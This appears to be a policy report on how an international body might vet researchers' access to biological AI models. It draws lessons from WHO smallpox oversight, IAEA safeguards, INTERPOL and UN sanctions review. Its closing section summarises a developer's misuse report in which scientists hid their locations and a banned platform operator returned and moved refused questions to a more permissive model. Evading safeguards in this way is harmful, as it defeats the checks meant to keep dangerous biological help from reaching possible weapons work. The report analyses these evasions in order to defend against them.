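A WHO committee wrote the first version of these rules in 1994, when anyone who wanted smallpox DNA generally had to ask someone who had it. Companies can now make DNA to order. According to WHO, its independent advisers concluded in 2015 that the risk of smallpox returning had increased and that creating the virus would become easier and cheaper. WHO updated its rules in 2016, but they are recommendations that each country is supposed to put into its own laws or safety guidelines. A DNA company has to follow them only if its government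 requires it to.

### The horsepox experiment

In January 2018, David Evans of the University of Alberta and his colleagues published an account of creating horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox does not infect people but is closely related to smallpox. Tonix, an American biotechnology company, had announced the work in March 2017 as part of a project to develop a safer smallpox vaccine, according to *The De Novo Synthesis of Horsepox Virus* (2017).

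Inglesby, who directed the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, objected that the publication would help anyone trying to recreate smallpox and so bypass all the restrictions on the existing stocks. Evans was a member of WHO's committee, but his team did not ask for its approval, and the committee heard about the work only after the team had finished it. WHO's rules did not require the team to ask, because the rules cover only smallpox virus and its DNA.

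The university's biosafety officers had approved the experiment, and the team reported that it complied with Canada's national standard. A biosafety review mainly considers whether an accident could harm laboratory staff or people nearby. Inglesby thought the greater danger came from the published information, which could affect any country. A wider review might also have made the experiment unnecessary, since CDC later said it would have shared its existing horsepox sample. By the time other scientists objected, only the journal could stop publication, and its internal committee chose to publish. Inglesby wanted such experiments to get special review before anyone funds or starts them.

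Not everyone thought the danger was so great. *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus* (DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall, 2017) concluded that making this kind of virus would remain technically difficult even after publication, which would rule out some malicious users. That assessment is now nine years old. Even if it was right, nobody outside Canada had a chance to assess the risk before the work began.

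A vetting scheme for AI could have the same gap if it covered only named models. A researcher who was refused access to one of them might get similar help from an unlisted model, or from two permitted models used together. The host should define the scheme by what a model can help someone do, and require developers to tell it about new models that come close to the limit before releasing them.

### Applying the smallpox model to AI

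WHO's inspectors visit two sites, whereas a vetting scheme might have 20,000 applicants a year in thousands of laboratories. But only a few companies run the strongest models, and when people use a model through an API, its weights stay with the company, much as the virus stays in the repository. An international team could inspect how each company vets users, monitors their queries and protects the weights. Visits every two years would be too infrequent, because these companies change their models and access rules within months. Yearly visits, with another before each major release, would be more useful.

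The committee also has an easier task than a panel vetting researchers for access to biological AI would have. Its published criteria cover the project and include no background check on the scientist. The reviewers probably know most applicants already, and the work takes place in a laboratory with colleagues and security staff. The virologist in Paraguay would be a stranger to any international panel. If a panel approved her vaccine project, she could use the same login to ask the model about something else. Approving the project would therefore offer little protection unless the developer checked that her use of the model matched the project.

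The WHO can effectively refuse a smallpox researcher because the virus is hard to get elsewhere and may be used only inside one of the two repositories. Once a developer has let people download a model's weights, an organization that vets researchers has nothing comparable to withhold. Smallpox is therefore a much better comparison for models accessed through an API, although the developer still has to cooperate.

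The United States and Russia have a strong reason to cooperate with WHO because, Tucker and Okutani argue, the Assembly would not have let them keep the virus without international review. OpenAI and Anthropic don't need the Assembly's permission to keep their models. WHO's authority also comes from having eradicated smallpox. Tucker and Okutani doubted that it could easily extend that authority even to anthrax or Ebola, which can be found in nature, and WHO has a weaker claim to authority over software.

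Several parts of the procedure could still work for biological AI. Governments could agree on the general rules and leave individual decisions to experts, as long as they also agreed not to reopen those decisions in the Assembly. Reviewers could ask whether a project needs a restricted model, approve it for a limited time and require a yearly progress report. The host could publish a short summary of each approved project, although companies would want to delay or shorten theirs to protect commercial secrets.

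A committee like WHO's would suit only a small number of requests. The earlier caseload estimate included 1,000 difficult applications a year, a hundred times as many as the smallpox committee assessed in 2018. Such a committee could reasonably handle a few dozen of the most dangerous projects, such as those where a researcher wants a developer to relax a model's safeguards for work on a virus that could cause a pandemic. It would have to meet far more often than once a year, and members would need to stand aside when their own institution applied.

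## What the International Atomic Energy Agency checks and what it leaves to states

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an organization of 180 states, is the usual model for proposals to police a dangerous technology internationally. Its inspectors check what governments do with nuclear material. Governments and plant operators check the people who handle the material, and the Agency only advises them on how. Vetting researchers for access to biological AI is much closer to these personnel checks than to the Agency's inspections.

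### How safeguards work

Safeguards are the measures the Agency uses to check that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. It applies them under agreements with states. Most states signed one because the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires it of members that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. Under the Agency's model text, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*, a state accepts safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, for the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that the material does not go into weapons. On 30 June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, according to the Agency.

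The state then declares what material it has, where it is and how each facility that handles it works. A national office keeps accounts of every delivery, shipment and loss, and reports them to the agency. Inspectors visit the sites and compare the operator's records with those reports, then compare both with the material itself. They count fuel assemblies, weigh containers, measure radiation and take samples for laboratories to analyse. Between visits, the agency relies on cameras and seals.

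Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships out 60 kg. Its books should show 190 kg. If inspectors measure 189.6 kg, 0.4 kg is unaccounted for. The Agency's statisticians work out how large a gap measurement error alone could produce. Any larger gap calls for an investigation, and one close to 8 kg would be very alarming, because the Agency treats that amount as roughly enough plutonium for a bomb.

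Accurate records of declared nuclear material don't rule out a secret plant. Iraq ran a hidden weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited the sites it had declared. States responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which supplements a state's safeguards agreement and gives inspectors more information and wider access. The Agency's analysts also study satellite images and open publications. Where a state has both agreements and the evidence is good enough, the Agency concludes that all of the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. According to the EU, the Agency drew this "broader conclusion" for 75 states in its latest annual results and had not finished evaluating another 63.

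The Agency does not judge a scientist's character in any of these steps. If the virologist in Paraguay were a nuclear chemist, the Agency would check how much uranium her laboratory held and whether the records matched. An inspector might interview her to find out what the laboratory had done with the uranium, but the Agency would not check her finances or criminal record. It could report that Paraguay had met its obligations without forming any opinion of her.

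### Who checks nuclear workers

Someone who works at a nuclear plant can steal material or sabotage equipment more easily than an outsider. The Agency covers this risk in *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats*, a guide for states, their regulators and plant operators. The Agency's main advice on guarding material and sites is in *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011), known to specialists by its document number, INFCIRC/225/Rev.5.

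In these recommendations, the Agency advises each state to adopt a policy on trustworthiness checks, which are background checks on people who will have access to sensitive material, sites or information. The state decides which jobs need a check and how officials should carry it out under its own privacy laws. It also chooses a "competent authority". *A State's Physical Protection Regime*, a workshop document on the recommendations, defines this as a government organization that performs nuclear security functions. According to a later IAEA planning document, the Agency recommends in the insider guide that people be assessed before they are hired and again throughout their employment.

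A technician who wants to work at a fuel plant in Brazil would therefore give her details to her employer and to Brazilian officials. They would confirm her identity, search national records and decide whether to let her in. The Agency would probably never learn her name. In January 2023, the Agency sent member states more detailed draft guidance, *Establishment and Implementation of a Trustworthiness Programme in Nuclear Security*. According to the IAEA's *Explanatory Note*, the draft is meant to help states set up and run these programmes.

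The recommendations are not legally binding by themselves, though some countries that supply nuclear material make them binding through their agreements with buyers. Since 1995, the Agency has also offered states a review on request, called the International Physical Protection Advisory Service, which uses INFCIRC/225 as a benchmark, according to the Stanley Center (2019). Visiting experts examine the state's laws and the security of its sites, then recommend improvements. They may ask how the state checks its nuclear workers, but they do not recheck each worker.

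A mistake about who can be trusted to work with plutonium could be catastrophic, but governments have never let the Agency make that decision, even after working with it for more than half a century. They are unlikely to share security files on virologists with a new vetting organization.

### How states can refuse an inspector

The Agency's Director General recruits inspectors, mainly people with backgrounds in physics, chemistry or engineering. They become international civil servants and may not take instructions from their own governments. The Board of Governors, the 35-country body that oversees the Agency, must approve each inspector. The Agency has between 250 and 300 inspectors. According to Nuclear Engineering International, they spent more than 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023, or about 50 days each.

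An approved inspector still needs the consent of each state she will visit. Under the IAEA's model agreement, a state can object when the Agency proposes her or at any time afterwards, and the Agency must then propose someone else. If a state's repeated refusals hinder inspections, the Director General can take the matter to the Board. The rule protects states from spies, but it also lets a government remove the inspectors who know its programme best.

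In September 2023, Iran withdrew its consent for several experienced IAEA inspectors. Rafael Grossi, the Agency's Director General, said they were about a third of its most experienced inspectors in Iran. He condemned the decision but acknowledged that Iran's safeguards agreement formally allowed it. Iran could therefore weaken the inspections without leaving the agreement, the IAEA's *Agreement Between Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, which has been in force since 1974.

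A vetting host should not copy this rule. Inspectors need consent because they enter a country and its nuclear plants, but a reviewer can read the virologist's file in Geneva. Governments might still ask for a right to reject reviewers, citing the risk of espionage. The host could let an applicant object to a particular reviewer, such as a competitor in her field, without giving her government the same power.

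### Iran's suspension of cooperation

Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States attacked three of them on 22 June. The Agency stopped its inspections when the attacks started and by the end of the month had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety, according to an early 2026 IAEA report. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the Agency, the Washington Examiner reported in *IAEA’s inability to enter Iran blocks oversight of nuclear program*. In the *U.S. Statement* (2025) to the Agency's Board that September, a delegate objected that the law placed "undue conditions" on cooperation.

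Some inspections resumed. The Agency visited the Bushehr power plant in late August, according to its November report (IAEA, 2025). On 9 September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would work after the attacks. By November, inspectors had visited almost all the undamaged facilities, Grossi told the Board (IAEA, 2025). But Iran had still not reported on the damaged sites or the material in them.

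Another war began on 28 February 2026. The Agency had stopped all field inspections in Iran that month and later resumed some work at the Bushehr plant, according to Grossi's June statement (IAEA, 2026). Inspectors returned to the plant from 12 to 15 September but had no access to other facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In a report to its members on 13 November, the Agency said it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use.

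The Agency last estimated Iran's stock of its most highly enriched uranium at 440.9 kg, as of 13 June 2025. It does not know how much there is now or where it is, or the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared the day before the first attacks. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) rightly stresses that a failure to verify is not evidence of diversion. But Iran has not offered a date for full inspections. In mid-November, its deputy foreign minister ruled out visits to the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's terms had been met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026).

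### The budget

The Agency's regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million, according to the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025). Member states fund it through assessed contributions. Verification, which is mostly safeguards, takes 39% of the operating part. The document also lists the cost of planned work that the regular budget doesn't cover and that needs donors.

| Work in 2026 | Regular budget, € million | Still needed from donors, € million |
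|---|---|---|
| Verification | 171.4 | 40.2 |
| Nuclear security, including guidance on insiders | 7.3 | 43.0 |
| All work except technical cooperation | 442.1 | 187.6 |

For every euro that members must pay towards nuclear security, the Agency needs almost six more from donors. The EU has complained that nuclear security work relies too heavily on voluntary money. This work includes the Agency's advice on checking people, so the task most like vetting has much weaker funding than inspections do. An organization that hosts vetting could have the same problem, since governments often treat security advice as optional even when they regard inspections as a legal duty.

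Inspections are short of money too. The budget for 2026 is the same in euros as in 2025, so inflation reduces what it can buy. According to the G-77 (2026), a group of developing countries that negotiates together with China, the 2027 plan repeats this freeze and amounts to a further 3.8% cut. Members also pay late. The EU said €124.2 million in contributions for 2025, nearly a third of the total, was still unpaid when members discussed that year's accounts. The Agency has these problems even though its budget is far larger than that of the BWC's support unit.

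### How the Board votes

Each of the 35 Board members has one vote. The *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* requires a two-thirds majority of those present and voting for the budget, and a simple majority for most other decisions. Abstentions do not count, but two-thirds of the Board must be present.

On 9 September 2026, the IAEA's Board of Governors reported Iran to the UN Security Council by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions. China, Russia and Niger voted against, and one country could not vote because it was behind on its dues (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A majority of the 26 votes for or against, or 14, would have been enough. Three earlier resolutions on Iran had passed with 20 votes in June 2024 (USIP's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* (2024)), 19 in November 2025 (JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status*)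 and 21 in June 2026 (Newsday). Russia and China opposed all four, and either could have blocked them under the consensus rule of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC).

Iran's mission in Vienna complained that the September resolution had been "nonconsensually adopted", according to The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*. The resolution was adopted without consensus, which members usually try to reach but the Statute does not require.

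The right to vote does not guarantee that the Board will decide quickly either. In June 2025, the Board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. The Statute required the Board to report this to the Security Council, but it twice delayed doing so to give Iran more time, according to a statement published by the UK government (2026). The Board sent the report 15 months after the finding. Two months later, most of Iran's nuclear sites were still closed to inspectors. Russia and China can veto any sanctions in the Council.

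Members find it even harder to change who sits on the Board. A history of the Board by VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna, describes failed attempts in the 1970s and 1980s. Members approved an amendment to enlarge the Board in 1999, but it has not come into force because fewer than the required two-thirds of them have ratified it. The IAEA notes that the number of ratifications needed keeps rising as new countries join. The designers of a vetting host's governing board should assume that its initial makeup will last for decades. The board should not vote on individual applicants, because governments could then trade approval of one country's scientists for approval of another's.

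### Would the same approach work for biological AI?

The argument that the IAEA works, so a similar body could vet users of biological AI, depends on at least six claims.

1. The IAEA does its own job well.
2. A vetting body could check researchers about as reliably as inspectors check nuclear material.
3. It would have a manageable number of things to check.
4. Governments would consent to the checks.
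5. They would get something in return that they value.
6. States could build the body before they needed it.

The Agency's record is good where governments cooperate. In 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities in 190 states, according to the IAEA (2025). A government that took plutonium from a declared store would run a serious risk of discovery. But the early inspections missed Iraq's secret programme, and North Korea expelled its inspectors and built bombs. The Agency still budgets €0.9 million a year to be ready to return to North Korea. It aims to detect diversion early rather than physically prevent it. Early detection is useful because a government needs time to turn diverted material into a weapon. If a vetted researcher gets dangerous instructions from a model, discovering this a month later is much less useful.

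The comparison between nuclear safeguards and vetting researchers is weakest in what each can measure. Removing plutonium leaves a gap in the accounts, but a researcher's record doesn't change when she decides to misuse a model. Her university still employs her, and her papers and grant are still genuine, so reviewers could repeat every check perfectly and find nothing wrong. The inspectorate for the chemical weapons treaty has no better answer, because it also relies on declarations of materials and plants.

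Some parts of a vetting scheme can be counted, though. Suppose 5,000 accounts used a restricted model in March, but only 4,990 belonged to people with valid credentials. An auditor could ask the developer to explain the other ten. The auditor could also check how many hours the developer took to suspend an account after a report of misuse. These checks would be a useful audit of the developer and resemble IAEA safeguards fairly closely, but they would not show whether the 4,990 approved users were trustworthy.

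The Agency's methods would also be hard to scale to every researcher. Its regular verification budget comes to about €130,000 a year for each facility, while the earlier estimate for vetting, roughly €5 million for 20,000 applicants, comes to €250 each. The lower figure is plausible because most applicants need far less attention than a nuclear plant, but it would not pay for repeated visits, laboratory tests and a team of analysts. An inspectorate could fund these only for a very small number of developers or projects.

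Vetting requires the researcher to agree to the check, the developer to agree to honour the result, and the researcher's government to agree to share any records the host needs. Researchers who want access will usually agree, whereas the Agency has to persuade governments. The host has another advantage over the Agency because it can withhold the credential when a government refuses to confirm an applicant's background. The applicant then gets no access to a model that runs on the developer's computers, while Iran keeps its uranium when it shuts out inspectors. An applicant can lose access because of her government's refusal even if she is honest and has no influence over it.

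Withholding a credential on these grounds would also count missing evidence against her, which the Agency is careful not to do with Iran. The host should at least tell her that it could not complete the check, and should not record that it found her unsuitable. It should also let her offer other evidence.

Governments accept safeguards partly because they get peaceful nuclear technology in exchange. The Agency expects to have €129.1 million in 2026 for technical cooperation, which includes projects such as cancer treatment and water management. In February 2026, the G-77 (2026) called for the budget to give promoting peaceful uses the same weight as the Agency's other main functions, and noted a target of €98 million in voluntary contributions to technical cooperation for 2027. Many countries that export reactors and fuel also refuse to sell to a state that has not accepted safeguards.

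Access to models such as GPT-Rosalind-6 could be an equally attractive benefit, but developers would control it. An international host could make a comparable offer only if developers promised access to everyone who passed vetting, perhaps with free use for poorer laboratories. Developers could also copy the nuclear exporters by refusing to let unvetted users use their most dangerous models.

The Agency also took decades to develop its current safeguards system. It opened in 1957 in Vienna's Grand Hotel. *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured* (Di Sario, 2026) repeats a legend that its laboratories were in a basement kitchen and that visitors reached the safeguards department through the laundry room. The model safeguards agreement for NPT members dates from the early 1970s, and the Additional Protocol from 1997. A vetting body would need no radiation laboratories and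 could start faster. But the nuclear industry was small in the Agency's first years, whereas several generations of AI models would be released if a vetting body took even five years to become competent.

The argument therefore fails as a case for vetting individuals. It supports inspecting the developers much better, as WHO inspects the two smallpox laboratories, because auditors would have records to compare. Governments would still have to make sure that developers let the auditors in.

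### What a vetting host could borrow

A vetting host could use the Agency's confidentiality rules almost unchanged. Under the IAEA's model agreement, a state can keep some sensitive design information on its own premises instead of sending it to Vienna, provided that inspectors can examine it there again when they need to. A drug company could likewise show a reviewer an unpublished research plan on a secure system without giving the host a copy. An IAEA arrangement with Iran, reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), also includes commitments to protect commercial secrets and respect the rights of individuals. A vetting host would need stronger versions of both commitments because almost all the information it held would be about individuals.

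The Agency is a poorer model for sharing information with member states. On 13 November, news organizations reported the contents of its confidential report on Iran the same day it was sent to governments. This is one more reason for an organization that hosts vetting not to share researchers' files with its member states.

A vetting organization would also need technical staff who stay long enough to learn the work. The Agency has permanent specialists in measurement, satellite images and data analysis, and it budgets €2.3 million a year to train safeguards staff. Its safeguards computing costs €18.2 million in 2026, including €2.1 million for security. The earlier cost estimate for vetting excluded software, and these figures suggest the omission could be large. A vetting system would be smaller than the Agency's, but intelligence services would have at least as much reason to break into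 it.

The Agency's practice of publishing standards would work well for biological AI, but the standards would need faster updates. *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS No 13* (Lackner, 2025) traces the Agency's physical protection guidance from its first version in 1972 through five revisions, the latest in 2010. Another revision is under way, and NTI (2026) wants it to draw on advances in security outside the nuclear field. A gap of more than 15 years would make criteria for AI models useless, which is another reason to let experts update them. Developers could make the criteria binding by writing them into their contracts, much as nuclear suppliers do with the Agency's recommendations.

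Peer review may be the easiest part to copy, because it needs neither a new treaty nor access to anyone's criminal record. A developer could invite specialists from other companies, universities and governments to study how it vets biologists. They could read a sample of anonymized decisions, test the system with invented applicants and return a year later to see what had changed. National authorities that check researchers could ask for the same service. But reviews by invitation miss the institutions that never ask, which may be the worst. Developers could reduce that problem by refusing to rely on any outside checker without a recent review.

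Some of those checkers would need help to pass. The IAEA already runs a programme for states with weak nuclear accounting, and it reports starting a new round in 2024 with Bangladesh, Bolivia, Cameroon and Ghana. A similar programme could help the virologist's university keep reliable records of who works there, and the BWC's planned cooperation mechanism could help it with a biosafety committee.

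## How international bodies decide about named individuals

Vetting researchers means deciding whether a named person may use a model. Few international bodies make decisions about named individuals. INTERPOL, the police organization with 196 member countries, does so when it circulates notices about wanted people, as does a committee of the UN Security Council when it adds people to a terrorism sanctions list. In their early years, both relied on what governments told them and gave the people concerned little chance to reply. Both now have independent reviewers, whose record is the best available guide to what appeals against a vetting host would involve.

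### INTERPOL's wanted-person notices

A red notice asks police forces around the world to find someone and, where their law allows it, hold that person while the requesting country seeks extradition. National police cannot issue one themselves, so they go through their country's National Central Bureau, which sends the request to INTERPOL's General Secretariat in Lyon. The request must identify the person, describe the alleged crime and cite a valid arrest warrant. For someone awaiting trial, the crime must normally carry a maximum sentence of at least two years.

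A task force in Lyon checks each request before INTERPOL publishes a notice seeking a person's arrest. INTERPOL's constitution forbids it from activity of a political, military, religious or racial character, so the staff look for signs that a government is pursuing a political opponent. They do not decide whether the person is guilty, and most of what they read comes from the government seeking the arrest.

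Hakeem al-Araibi, a footballer whom Australia had accepted as a refugee from Bahrain, went on holiday to Thailand in November 2018. Thai police arrested him on a red notice that Bahrain had requested. INTERPOL does not allow countries to use notices against refugees who have fled them, and it cancelled this one within days. But Bahrain then asked for his extradition, and Thailand kept him in prison until February 2019.

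Governments still try to use INTERPOL in political disputes. *CCF launches new online portal* (Reynolds, 2026), a page from the London law firm Peters and Peters, mentions that UN experts reported in March 2026 on Nicaragua's alleged use of INTERPOL's channels. The news items under the firm's *Argentina seeks INTERPOL action linked to Falklands Sea Lion project* include a Turkish request in August for a red notice against the Israeli prime minister. British officials reportedly warned INTERPOL that any Argentine requests over the Falklands project would be political. A request does not mean that INTERPOL published anything improper, but its staff have to judge each one.

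A person who objects to a notice can complain to the Commission for the Control of INTERPOL's Files (CCF). It has two chambers, one that supervises how INTERPOL handles data and one that decides individual requests, according to the CCF's *Activity Report*. People can ask what data INTERPOL holds about them, ask it to correct or delete the data, or ask the CCF to reconsider an earlier decision because of new information, according to Red Notice Law Journal. Under a statute in force since 2017, the CCF's decisions bind INTERPOL and must include reasons. The CCF has four months to answer an access request after accepting it as admissible, and nine months for a deletion request. The country that supplied the data can ask the CCF to withhold some of it from the applicant.

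The CCF considered five requests from individuals at its 1986 session. According to Red Notice Law Journal (2026), a law firm's blog, the CCF received 975 admissible requests in 2017 and a record 2,586 in 2024. Demand for review can therefore more than double in seven years once people learn that it exists. These figures don't measure misuse, because they include requests from people who only want to know whether INTERPOL has a file on them, and because more lawyers now know how to apply.

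The Commission for the Control of INTERPOL's Files (CCF) has struggled to keep up with requests. In February 2026, the European Criminal Bar Association, whose members defend people named in INTERPOL alerts, listed delays and the disclosure of evidence first among its concerns (ECBA, 2026). Defence lawyers can be expected to complain about both, but the CCF has itself acknowledged delays, according to *Commission for the Control of INTERPOL's Files Acknowledges and Addresses Delays* (Bromund, Grossman and Magri, 2026). Since 26 March 2026, the CCF has accepted requests only through a new online portal, which should at least reduce paperwork.

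*INTERPOL Adopts Changes to CCF Statute and Rules* (Bromund, Magri and Grossman, 2026) reports that INTERPOL's General Assembly, where every member country has a vote, amended both INTERPOL's data rules and the CCF's statute in November 2025. By February 2026, INTERPOL was inviting contributions to a review of the statute. The CCF's chair described it as an integral part of INTERPOL in *Speech by CCF Chairperson Teresa McHenry and Vice-Chairperson Mohamed Kamara* (McHenry and Kamara, 2025). The CCF decides cases independently, but it depends on INTERPOL's member countries for its budget and for its members, whom the General Assembly elects.

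### The UN terrorism sanctions list

The Security Council set up its sanctions committee in 1999 under resolution 1267, with the same 15 members as the Council. Any UN member can propose a name and submit a statement of the case against that person, and the committee adds the name if none of the 15 objects within a short deadline. Every country must then freeze the person's assets, refuse her entry and stop anyone from supplying her with arms. The committee most recently reported adding one man in March 2026 (UN Security Council, *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Adds One Entry*, 2026).

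The committee publishes a summary of its reasons, but the government that proposed the name can keep its evidence secret, even from other committee members. Members may therefore approve a name because they trust the government that proposed it. For years, people on the list could not find out what the evidence against them was, and a single member could keep them there by objecting to their removal.

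The UN added Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, to its sanctions list in October 2001, and the European Union froze his assets under a regulation that copied the list. In September 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the regulation as it applied to him, because the EU had not told him the evidence against him or given him an effective way to contest it. The Court reviewed only the European law that carried out the Security Council's decision and claimed no power over the Council itself. The ruling still put the whole system under pressure, because European governments could no longer be sure of enforcing the list.

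The EU then gave Kadi the committee's summary of reasons and listed him again, but he won again. In its second judgment, in July 2013, the Court held that the authorities must support at least one of their reasons with solid facts. Judges may read secret evidence without showing all of it to the person concerned. If the authorities refuse to show it to the judges, the judges must decide without it. By then the UN committee had taken Kadi off its list, 11 years after it put him on.

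According to the Charity and Security Network, the Council created an Ombudsperson in resolution 1904 of 2009 to examine requests for removal. The Ombudsperson asks governments for evidence, interviews the person and sends the committee a report with a recommendation. Since 2011, one member can no longer block a removal the Ombudsperson recommends just by objecting in the committee. The name comes off after 60 days unless all 15 members agree to keep it or one of them refers the case to the full Council.

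By September 2024 the committee had decided 102 cases through this procedure, granting 71 requests and denying 31, according to the Ombudsperson, former Malaysian chief justice Richard Malanjum (2024, *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson*). A removal rate of 70% suggests that many listings were not justified when reviewed independently, although some people may have belonged on the list when they were added and changed later. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2018) had reported 57 removals in 74 cases, so the committee granted only 14 of the next 28 requests, or half. The weakest listings may have been removed first, but 28 cases are too few to be sure.

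Malanjum still depended on governments for evidence. In the two cases he completed between March and September 2024, seven states did not answer him. Since it opened, his office has signed 22 agreements or arrangements for access to classified information, plus one ad hoc arrangement. He wanted more in place before cases begin, because strict deadlines leave little time to negotiate during a case. He received no new petitions in those six months, and thought that people on the list often did not know his office existed.

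His predecessor, the Swiss judge Daniel Kipfer Fasciati, resigned in 2021 because he thought the office's contracts and its place inside the UN secretariat left it too little independence. The Ombudsperson also covers only the Islamic State and Al-Qaida list, and people on the UN's other sanctions lists have a weaker procedure. The Council can also remove names, as well as add them, for political reasons. In November 2025 the Council itself removed Syria's new president, and delegates welcomed the step as help for the country's economy, according to a UN press release reposted by VisionFund (2025).

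### Why a refused applicant may have no court

Kadi could sue because the EU had frozen his money under its own law, but a researcher refused by an international host would probably have nobody to sue. States give international organizations immunity from national courts so that no single member can control them through its judges. The UN's immunity, which would apply to the BWC's support unit, covers every form of legal process unless the UN waives it. WHO has very similar protection, and the founders of a new body would almost certainly write the same into its treaty.

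Courts have found some limits to international organizations' immunity. In *Waite and Kennedy v Germany* (1999), two computer programmers employed by outside companies had worked at the European Space Agency's centre in Darmstadt. When their contracts ended, they claimed in a German labour court that they had become the agency's own staff. The German judges accepted the agency's immunity, and the programmers complained to the European Court of Human Rights that this denied them access to a court. They lost, but the Court said it mattered whether they had a reasonable alternative way to protect their rights. They did, since they could go to the agency's own appeals board or sue the companies that had hired them out.

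A researcher in Germany could use that reasoning against a host with no appeals procedure, but it is not a reliable protection. In 2013 the same Court accepted the UN's immunity in a case brought by relatives of people killed at Srebrenica, even though the relatives had nowhere else to bring their claim against the UN. The Court also has no authority over Paraguay or the United States.

In *Jam v International Finance Corporation* (2019), the US Supreme Court ruled that international organizations covered by a 1945 statute have only as much immunity as foreign governments have today, so people can sue them over some commercial activities. The corporation, the World Bank's arm for lending to private companies, had helped to pay for a coal power plant in the Indian state of Gujarat. Farmers and fishermen who said the plant had damaged their land and water sued in Washington, where the corporation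 has its headquarters. Lower courts later dismissed the case because the conduct that caused the harm had mostly taken place in India.

The virologist in Paraguay might argue that a host that charged AI companies fees was engaging in commerce, but an American judge could easily reply that vetting is regulation. The Supreme Court also noted that an organization's charter can give it fuller immunity than the statute does, and the UN has such protection.

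She might do better challenging whoever acted on the refusal. If European law required developers to turn away people without a credential, she could challenge that requirement in a European court, much as Kadi did. Under a voluntary scheme, she would have no such law to challenge, because the company would have chosen to decline her as a customer. The host would also benefit from providing its own independent hearing, since a proper appeals body is the best argument it could offer a European judge for respecting its immunity.

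### What the host would need to know, and from whom

INTERPOL and the sanctions committee get most of their information from governments that want action taken against the person named. A vetting host would need several kinds of records, each with its own weakness.

| Information | Who holds it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Convictions and charges | Police and courts | Patchy records; political prosecutions |
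| Intelligence on a person or institute | A few governments' security services | They share only a conclusion, or nothing |
| Employment, discipline and laboratory safety | Universities, companies, military institutes | The employer protects itself or punishes a critic |
| Use of restricted models | AI developers | The account may not identify the person typing |

Criminal records look the easiest to check, because the host could ask applicants for a police certificate, as many countries do for visas, without needing any agreement with the police. But convictions can be hard to interpret. An Iranian court convicted Ahmadreza Djalali, a Swedish-Iranian specialist in disaster medicine, of espionage in 2017 and sentenced him to death. UN human rights experts called his detention arbitrary. A reviewer who treated every espionage conviction as disqualifying would have excluded him by relying on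 the judgment of the government that imprisoned him.

Democracies make mistakes too. In January 2021 American prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with hiding his links to China. They dropped the case a year later. During that year, a background check would have found a federal indictment that looked serious, but the reviewer could have learned almost nothing from it about whether he was dangerous. The host should record charges as charges, look for the outcome and ask the applicant about them.

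Intelligence would be much harder to get. A security service that shares intelligence may expose how it was obtained, and services usually forbid recipients to pass their material on. They would be especially cautious with a host whose staff came from dozens of countries, some of them rivals. The Ombudsperson's 22 agreements took about 14 years, even though the list is directed at terrorists whom nearly every government opposes. Agreements about virologists would probably take longer.

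A government might also send false information on purpose. Governments have invented charges to obtain red notices, and one could similarly accuse an exiled scientist of planning an attack. It could also harm a rival country's laboratory with a rumour that nobody can check, or falsely vouch for its own scientists. Employers have similar motives. A university could describe a researcher as unreliable because it wants to get rid of her for complaining about its biosafety.

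The host can more easily resist a false accusation from a distant government if it requires a second, independent source before relying on a damaging claim. Three governments that repeat one ally's report amount to a single source, and a reviewer who sees only their conclusions cannot tell that they share an origin.

### The scientists whom Anthropic blocked

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used the company's Claude models in ways that could have supported biological weapons. The scientists hid that they were working in regions the company does not serve. Anthropic banned the accounts but did not claim that anyone intended harm.

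In the first case, in May 2026, Claude's safety filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that affect how it spreads and escapes immunity. The researchers appeared to be civilians, but the work was to be done at a military research institute. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists, disguised their locations and used a service that did not store their messages. The platform's operator was banned but returned within days. He also used a competitor's more permissive model for questions that Claude would refuse.

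The other cases were no easier to judge. One researcher at a credible institution spent weeks planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals, though the filters restricted him to Anthropic's weakest models. Another scientist used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application on poxviruses in about an hour, through an account that a reseller shared among more than a dozen customers. Two more worked on venoms and toxins with government support and said their aims were medical. One of these two asked Claude to describe a toxin vaguely in progress reports, which could mean concealment or ordinary caution about unpublished work.

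Outsiders cannot check any of this, because Anthropic withheld the names, countries and techniques to protect the scientists. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* repeats the company's account without adding evidence. Anthropic, which runs a trusted access programme, also concludes that such programmes are the only safe way to offer advanced biology. But some facts in the report weaken the alarming reading. When the company examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of states it considers adversaries, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

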